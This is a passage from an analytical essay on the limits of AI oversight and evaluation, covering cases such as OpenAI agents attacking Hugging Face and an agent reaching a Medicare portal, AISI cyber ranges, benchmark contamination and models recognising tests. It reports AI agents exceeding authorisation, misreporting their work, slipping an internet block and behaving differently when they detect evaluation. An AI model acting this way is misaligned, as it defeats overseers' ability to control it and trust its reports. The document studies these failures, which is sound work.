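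OpenAI controlled what the outsiders could examine. It limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the warning signs in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of its safeguards and its handling of the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, apart from cases it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. It also admits that it was wary of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators.

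Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who complained that the investigators lacked relevant files and that "we don't know how deep that hack went into OpenAI systems". METR estimates that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July. Missing files were therefore a smaller obstacle than the limits on what the investigators could ask. Those limits kept them from finding out how deep the hack went, however skilled they were.

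Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The failures before the attack were in interpreting what the team had seen in May and deciding what to do about it. METR and Redwood published their joint report on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began.

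### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received notice on 10 September, 84 days later.

That was also 52 days after OpenAI had connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, but the two dates don't show whether the company was slow to detect the Medicare access or slow to report it. If it found the access during its July investigation, most of the delay came after detection, while it decided what to report and to whom. If it found the access only in September, while going through old records, detection was slow, possibly because of the volume of agent activity.

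The government's oversight failed at the first step. It did not know that anything had happened, so it could not assess the incident or look for damage. More staff who understood AI models would have helped only if some of them had been watching the portal's own access logs. Otherwise, the government depended on the developer to report the incident.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic simple enough to check without technical expertise. The government pays many welfare benefits fortnightly, based on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the figures differed and the person could not produce old payslips or other evidence, the government treated the average as real income and demanded money back.

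The method fails for anyone whose income is uneven. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The annual total is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. Under the scheme, the person would appear to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

Officials had reason to know this was unlawful before the scheme began. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that using averages this way did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention the problem. In March 2017 a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that a debt based on averaging had no legal basis. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher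 body, but the government did not appeal and kept raising debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017, but the commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt raised this way was unlawful. The following May it promised to refund A$721 million. Correction took about five years from the 2014 advice or more than two and a half years from the tribunal's ruling, depending on which counts as detection.

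Speed played some part in the harm. Automation let the government send far more demands than its staff could have issued by checking each case, so the error reached many more people. But oversight failed because officials with the power to stop the scheme did not act, even though lawyers and a tribunal member had interpreted it correctly. More capacity to interpret the scheme would not have fixed this, because the same officials would have ignored the extra advice.

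### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A Wisconsin trial judge had a COMPAS score for Eric Loomis when sentencing him in 2013. Loomis argued that this violated his rights, partly because the tool's maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), would not disclose how it calculated the score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score must not determine a sentence and that reports containing one must carry written warnings.

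The court restricted a tool whose method it could not verify. Rost attributes this to trade secrecy, arguing that anyone trained in statistics could assess the model if the company opened it up. Research by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in 2018 partly supports this view. They found that volunteers with no training predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, as did a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions. These results show that a complicated tool was unnecessary. They do not prove that COMPAS itself was simple, but they make it hard to argue that the prediction was beyond a court's understanding.

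Outsiders could also learn a good deal without seeing the formula. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared Florida defendants' scores with whether they later reoffended. Among those who did not, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received high scores. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

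Both could be right. In an invented example, two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. A tool flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 12 reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
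| Reoffenders whom the tool flags | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| People wrongly flagged among those who will not reoffend | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet an innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged. Forced disclosure, Rost's remedy for the secrecy, would let courts check the calculation. Someone would still have to decide which of the two measures of fairness should count, a moral and legal choice that can't be settled by reading the formula.

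Of the five cases, COMPAS is the hardest to assign a date, because courts have used it for many years and it had no single breakdown. The clearest failure was in observation. Defendants could not inspect the method, and Rost notes that no body monitors such tools across the states or systematically investigates their errors. The 2016 ruling corrected how judges may use the scores but left the method secret.

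### Complexity is one cause of delay among several

| Case | Event | Detection | Explanation | Correction | Main failed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | 6 May 2010 | Same day | 30 September 2010 | Trading pauses from June 2010; audit trail complete in July 2024 | Interpret, correct |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Warning signs in late May; victim disclosed the attack on 16 July | Cause on 20 July; independent report on 26 August | Access cut on 13 July; OpenAI began stopping tests on 19 July | Interpret, decide |
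| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Government learned of it on 10 September | Unclear | Unclear | Observe |
| Robodebt | 2015–2019 | Legal advice in 2014 | Tribunal ruling in March 2017; Royal Commission in July 2023 | November 2019; refunds promised in May 2020 | Decide, correct |
| COMPAS | Loomis sentenced in 2013 | ProPublica's analysis in 2016 | Partial, from 2016 | Partial, in July 2016 | Observe |

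Robodebt alone shows that an oversight gap does not require a complex system. The scheme lasted for years and affected hundreds of thousands of people. COMPAS is a weaker example because its developer never opened the model to general inspection.

Complexity did not guarantee a long gap either. Claude Fable 5 was as complex as anything in the table, yet its oversight went through all five steps in about three weeks. That case was easier than the Hugging Face attack in one important way, because Amazon's researchers had found a specific technique that others could repeat, whereas METR had to reconstruct the behaviour of hundreds of agents from partly false records.

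Speed and complexity still had effects of their own. The Flash Crash happened too quickly for any review, and an automatic halt helped without anyone having to understand the cause. OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies a slower version of the same idea. Complexity made METR's conclusions less certain, because the investigators had to rely on AI agents they knew were unreliable. But the longest delays in the table came from a dispute over who would build and pay for a database, and from officials who disregarded legal advice.

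These cases bear on the claim that oversight lacks a body able to understand and act. In the Robodebt case, people understood the problem, but nobody was independent enough to make the government act on it. In the Medicare case, even a capable body could have done nothing until it received the information. Only the attempt to explain the Hugging Face attack closely resembles the review queue described earlier, because both involved more material than people could interpret. Even there, OpenAI had excluded some of the most important questions before the reading began.

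Five hand-picked cases cannot show how often each cause is responsible. They come from different countries and fields, and the dates depend partly on what counts as detection. Rost's comparison of six governance arrangements has a similar weakness, since some of the weakest institutions in it oversaw the most capable AI systems. A fairer test would follow one agency as it handled both simple and complex systems, and compare how long it took with each.

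The five failures in the table are also a biased sample, because all of them eventually came to light. Gaps that nobody has noticed are probably more common in complex systems, where a harmful action is easier to miss among thousands of others. The comparison may therefore understate how much complexity matters, even though it rules out complexity as the only cause.

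## What an evaluation result can and cannot show

Evaluation may find a hazard before it leads to an incident like the Hugging Face attack, but only if people can measure the hazard. The first premise of the evaluation argument (E1) is that they can. AISI's tests of hacking ability support this premise well, as does a case in which test results stopped a product launch.

### What tests have revealed and changed

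AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. By May a newer version had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range that focuses on the computers controlling industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts.

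AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It has stronger defences, and AISI did not plant a route through them. The model starts with a network connection but no login for the company's systems. It has to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research division's chief administrator account. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models found their own route to the hash.

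| Reported | Range | Model | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
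| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Experts could not have worked this out by discussion. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Engadget) reports that AISI's own staff had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. They were among the best-informed people in the world on the subject, and the test proved them wrong the first time they used it.

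Test results have also led a developer to change its plans. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. In internal tests, the model had sometimes exceeded its authorisation without checking with the user and had not always reported its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The same model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits.

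According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the press report that revealed the results did not name. OpenAI delayed the model even though it wanted to sell it, so the tests evidently mattered. But OpenAI chose the tests and set the passing standard itself, two months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and while it was under heavy scrutiny.

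Nearly two months later OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's accompanying document, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the last version on sale. The two did about equally well on most tests of whether a model acts as people intend, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly over problems with honest reporting. Without the scores and the bar, outsiders can't tell how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than GPT-6.1 Astra at reporting honestly.

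### Four inferences from a test to the world

An evaluator who knows that a model solved Zero Energy still has to make inferences about construct validity, elicitation, sampling and transfer before concluding that the model endangers real companies.

Construct validity is the degree to which a task measures what it is meant to measure. The hazard is that someone uses a model to break into an organisation and do damage. Zero Energy measures whether the model can obtain one password hash. That is a sensible proxy, since an attacker with the administrator's account can do almost anything on that part of the network, but it doesn't test whether the model can steal the data or stay unnoticed.

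Many benchmarks have worse proxies. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, gives the example of English datasets used to represent culture as a whole. It also cites 2024 research that found that scores on AI safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general ability. A developer could use such a benchmark to report that its new model is safer when the model is mainly more capable.

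Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. On The Last Ones, AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so a higher one would probably have raised its score. AISI also switched off the OpenAI models' safeguards against hacking before running them on Zero Energy. This was the right choice for measuring ability, but the results do not show what an ordinary customer can get the public versions to do.

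The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is fair as far as elicitation goes, because better tools or human guidance could have improved the models' performance. But other conditions made the task easier than AISI had intended. A badly configured router let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. A Windows feature that protects passwords was also off, because it did not work well in the simulation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists these among many caveats in AISI's technical report. The results are therefore a floor for what the models can do on this range, but not necessarily for what they could do against a real company with similar defences.

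Sampling concerns how many runs an evaluator makes and which tasks they cover. If Mythos Preview solves The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the standard 95% confidence interval for its long-run success rate is about 7% to 65%. The rise from 3 to 6 successes between April and May is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The new success on Cooling Tower is better evidence.

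GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve wins were also all on one network. They show that it can beat Zero Energy reliably, but testing it on twelve different networks would have shown more about how it performs on networks in general.

Testing a model's tendencies, rather than its abilities, requires tasks that resemble everyday use. To check GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool. That is a large sample of what people at OpenAI ask for, but a hospital or a small accounting firm will ask for other things, and may give the model access to records that OpenAI's staff never would.

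Transfer is the step from the test environment to the real one. Zero Energy has no human defenders and all its machines are on site, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The caveats are therefore little reassurance for a company with old software and no security staff.

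### Why a test can show presence but not absence

If a model breaks into a network once, that is enough to show it can, provided the evaluator rules out a few alternatives, such as a leaked answer or a fault in the test. A failure has many more possible explanations. The prompt may have been poor, the budget too small or the tools unsuitable, or the model may have met an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested.

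Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower range in April, but AISI pointed out that it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. The version that succeeded in May was newer, so nobody knows whether the April version could have succeeded with more help. Still, anyone who took the April result as a reliable upper limit on Mythos's abilities would have been wrong within about a month.

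The difference is easily lost when results are reported to the public. In April, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* said that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". AISI had written only that it could not say for sure whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, because its test ranges at the time had no active defenders.

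An evaluation can also miss a capability by chance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of succeeding at an attack on each attempt. An evaluator who stops after ten attempts has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 50 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, those 50 attempts would cost $8,400.

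Failures are still some evidence of what a model can't do. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on a range that two later models solved, which is decent evidence that it is worse at hacking than they are. If a model also fails much easier tasks, with expert help and a generous budget, an evaluator can reasonably believe it lacks the ability. How much failure should be enough is a matter of judgement and depends on how bad the harm would be.

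Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after internal tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" cyber capabilities at the level it calls critical. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Under a rule like this, a developer responds to doubt by taking precautions rather than assuming the model is safe. In September the company concluded that the model had reached the critical level.

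### What 300 clean runs establish

Some hazards are occasional failures, such as an agent deleting files it had no permission to touch. For these, the evaluator wants to know how often the failure occurs. Suppose a model completes 300 test runs without failing.

Let *p* be the true chance of failure in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

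(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the bound at roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. If people use the model a million times a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures daily. That figure is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero, but 300 clean runs are too few to distinguish between the two.

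| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound per run | Failures a day that remain possible at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 100 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 97% chance of getting through a test of 300 runs without a failure. If it is then used a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. This hardly matters if the failures are spelling mistakes, but it might if the model is an agent that can make payments.

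All these figures assume that the test inputs are a random sample of real use, which they almost never are. Evaluators often write a few scenarios and repeat each one. If the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the scenario determines whether the model fails, the evaluator has only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 1% to almost 10%.

Leaving situations out of an evaluation weakens it more than repeating them does. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, 1% of them are of some unusual kind, perhaps in a language the evaluators do not speak, and the model fails half of those. That would be 5,000 failures a day. A test without any such requests would find none of these failures, even if evaluators ran it three million times.

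### Ceilings and faulty benchmarks

A test can also be too easy to measure the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 12 out of 12 is consistent with any success rate on Zero Energy from about 78% to 100%, and a far more capable successor would get the same score. AISI can still compare the time and money each model needs. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But these figures only rank the models on a task both can do, and don't measure what either could do on a harder one.

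When models can pass the hardest available tests, estimates of their progress also become unreliable. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It was unclear whether the pace had changed again or the two models were a one-time jump.

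Ho and colleagues list this problem, known as saturation, among five limits of benchmarks. Another is data leakage, in which a model has seen the test questions during training and so performs better on the test than it will in use. They also object that benchmarks mostly judge fixed outputs and so miss what happens over a long exchange with a user. Their other objection is that benchmarks focus on accuracy, when an organisation may care more about whether the system improved its work.

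Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 studies of problems with benchmarks. One basic problem is that researchers often cannot trace who made a dataset, when or how. According to one of the studies, more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. Errors in a benchmark's answer key also distort scores. If 1 in 20 answers were wrong, a perfect model would score about 95%, and a small difference between two leading models could be due to those errors alone.

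The review selected papers whose main subject is the faults of benchmarks, so it gives a good catalogue of what can go wrong but no estimate of how many benchmarks have each fault. It also stops at the end of 2024 and covers automated benchmarks rather than red teaming, so it does not apply directly to exercises like Zero Energy. Still, the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, so a badly made benchmark could lead regulators to misclassify a model.

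### Watching systems after release

If test inputs do not resemble real use, an obvious answer is to monitor real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which CAISI belongs to, examines how well this works. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report found wide agreement that monitoring after release is necessary, but few tested methods for doing it.

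Failures are harder to recognise in use than in a test, where the evaluator knows the right answer. In use, the right answer often arrives late, is hard to establish or never becomes available. A bank that uses a model to assess loans will learn in a few years which borrowers defaulted, but it will never learn whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Participants also said that organisations often have no baseline to compare results with and no plan for responding when they notice something odd.

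The information is also scattered. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless they share this, and privacy law or commercial contracts may prevent them from doing so. Records of what a system did can be spread over many computers, and employees sometimes use AI tools through personal accounts that their employer cannot see. Some participants complained that databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage. These databases are poor evidence of how common a failure is, since a dull failure that happens every day may never make the news.

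Rare failures are hard to find even with good records. Suppose a company's staff check 1,000 randomly chosen uses out of a million each day. If the system fails in 1% of uses, they will find about ten failures a day. If it fails once in 100,000 uses, it will fail about ten times a day and the staff will find one failure about every 100 days. Checking suspicious cases instead of random ones would catch more failures, but only of the kinds the staff already know how to recognise.

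The workshops took place in April and May 2025, and the report records what people found difficult, not how often monitoring fails. Some practices have since improved. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. Monitoring also worked on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, although the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint. But OpenAI controlled the computers involved and could read everything the agent did. A government agency that buys access to a model is in a much weaker position, and nobody can monitor every copy of a model whose weights are public.

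### Harms that no test of a model contains

Some harms come from the combined effect of many AI outputs, so evaluating any one output or system would not reveal them. Suppose residents start using AI to write objections to building plans. Each letter is polite, accurate and legal, and a model that writes them would pass any safety test. But if the council receives twenty times as many letters as before, it may stop reading them, and residents will have lost a way to influence decisions.

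A test can show that a model drafts contracts as well as a junior lawyer, but not whether law firms will then hire fewer junior lawyers. That depends on what clients will pay for, what rival firms do and whether cheaper contracts lead people to order more of them. Researchers can study this, but they need employment records, and they get an answer only after the effect has begun. A controlled trial that gives the model to some offices and not others would help, though it would not show what happens when every firm in the market has it.

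To keep their study manageable, Rao and colleagues left out economic trends and indicators of how society is doing. They still report a related gap in incident logs, which work badly when a harm is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them.

Interactions between AI systems are easier to test in principle, because evaluators can put several systems in a simulation, but the number of possible combinations makes this hard in practice. Fifty different systems can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, even before accounting for what the systems are doing or how many copies are running. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of just a few models. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, so testing one agent alone would have shown nothing about how hundreds of them would use a shared message board.

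The case for technical evaluation is much stronger for some hazards than for others. Evaluation works well for abilities that a model can demonstrate in a contained setting, such as hacking. It works less well for rare failures, and badly for harms that depend on how many people use a system and how everyone else responds.

### Will better science close the gap?

Defenders of evaluation can reply that the field is young and that many of its faults have known remedies. Evaluators can run more trials, check their answer keys and take their tasks from real use. Lee Tiedrich, a professor who writes on AI policy, is hopeful in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), published on the OECD's website. She accepts that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance, but she sees a growing consensus among experts and governments that the gap needs closing soon.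 Better evaluation, she argues, would reduce policymakers' uncertainty and let them decide more quickly and confidently. It could also reduce the cost of operating AI and help people judge when to trust it.

AISI's record partly supports this. In 2023 its staff tested hacking ability by asking chatbots questions. They moved on to short hacking puzzles, then to The Last Ones, and by December 2026 to a defended network without a planted weakness. Each new test was closer to the real hazard and addressed a criticism of the previous one.

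The models have improved at least as quickly as the tests. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy range. Even at the February estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, capabilities would more than double in that time, so a range that is hard enough when engineers design it may be too easy by the time they finish. Evaluators could design tests for more capable future models, as AISI tried to do, but that requires forecasting what those models will be able to do, and AISI's forecast was wrong.

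More test runs and more realistic tasks would reduce the uncertainty about rare failures, but a failed attempt would still not prove that a capability is absent. They would also do little for harms that arise only once many people are using the system, like the flood of letters to the council.

Sometimes the obstacle to measurement is contractual rather than scientific. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school, with its own experts on AI governance, that was about to license a new AI platform under a contract prohibiting the school from carrying out any "test or review" of the system. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations, but a buyer with less expertise might have signed without noticing it.

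## When developers and models adapt to the test

The second premise of the evaluation argument (E2) is that a measurement stays valid once it becomes known. However, a test that is accurate when evaluators first use it can be misleading a year later. Developers may train a model on the test's questions or design the model to score well, and the model may recognise the test and behave differently.

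### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of problem in a 1975 conference paper on British monetary policy, which he reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He wrote that a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018).

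The blog post *goodharts law* (2018) reproduces Goodhart's later account of what prompted his law. Central banks had set targets for the money supply because it had been a good predictor of other things they cared about. Goodhart thought the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 might have weakened those relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He meant the law as a humorous, throwaway line. The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target, is stronger than the original, which describes only a tendency.

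The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion by studying social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, a school programme paid private contractors based on how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores stopped measuring what the children had learned, and the teaching got worse. Campbell's law adds this second harm to Goodhart's. If AI developers concentrate on a published score, they may neglect whatever the test leaves out.

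### Leaked questions in SWE-bench Verified

Data leakage, also called contamination, is the presence of test material in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, is a well-documented case. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had removed defective problems from an older set. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

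OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two faults in the benchmark, one of which was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for 15 turns to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much in the strongest cases of contamination.

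The tests themselves were also faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. In one, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected many correct solutions. The defect rate among the other 362 problems is unknown because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with.

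Faulty tests lower a model's score, while contamination raises it. A model that has memorized the original fix can also pass a faulty test that a good programmer would fail, because it can supply a name that the test requires but the problem doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included information from release notes about a parameter that the tests required. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It did not estimate how many points came from memorization, so the audit does not show that the models had stopped improving.

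OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, in which its checks had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then described a further audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The known faults in SWE-bench Pro are therefore mostly badly written tests, which would have been there even if no developer had tried to raise a model's score.

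### Volkswagen's emissions software

A developer can also adapt to a test without having seen the questions, if it knows what the test rewards. Volkswagen did this deliberately by writing software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an official emissions test and reduced its pollution until the test was over. In 2015 the EPA accused the company of selling about 482,000 such cars in the United States. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

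The laboratory had measured the exhaust correctly, but the cars behaved differently outside it. A more precise laboratory test would have missed this discrepancy, which researchers at West Virginia University found by fitting instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco draw the comparison with AI. They warn that developers could deliberately build systems that behave differently under test, though they give no example of a developer that has done so. Milder forms of optimisation are harder to condemn, because training a model on thousands of programming tasks that resemble a benchmark may make it a better programmer as well as raise its score. In Campbell's time, people who agreed that the Texarkana contractors had cheated still disagreed about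 whether teachers could coach pupils on similar questions from other tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the test, but an AI model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it. In 2025, in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming (covert action against the developer's wishes), Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later that year, the share of tests with such comments rose from 20% to 80% during training. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *EvalDetectBench* and warn that they are lower bounds, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

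Li and colleagues also asked 12 models directly whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. For a pair with one record of each kind, a model's answers rate the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

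But recognising a test does not always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in similar situations in real use and in a safety test, which measured whether agents respect warnings they come across while working. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models remarked that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better in tests than on the road.

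The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they recognized it as a test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference. Telling them the right purpose raised their scores substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered them substantially. This makes it unlikely that the link between guesses and behaviour is a coincidence, although the test cases only roughly matched the real ones and one company's researchers ran the whole study.

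A newer model may behave more like the cars. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 the chance to take an illegitimate shortcut. It did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The comparison comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

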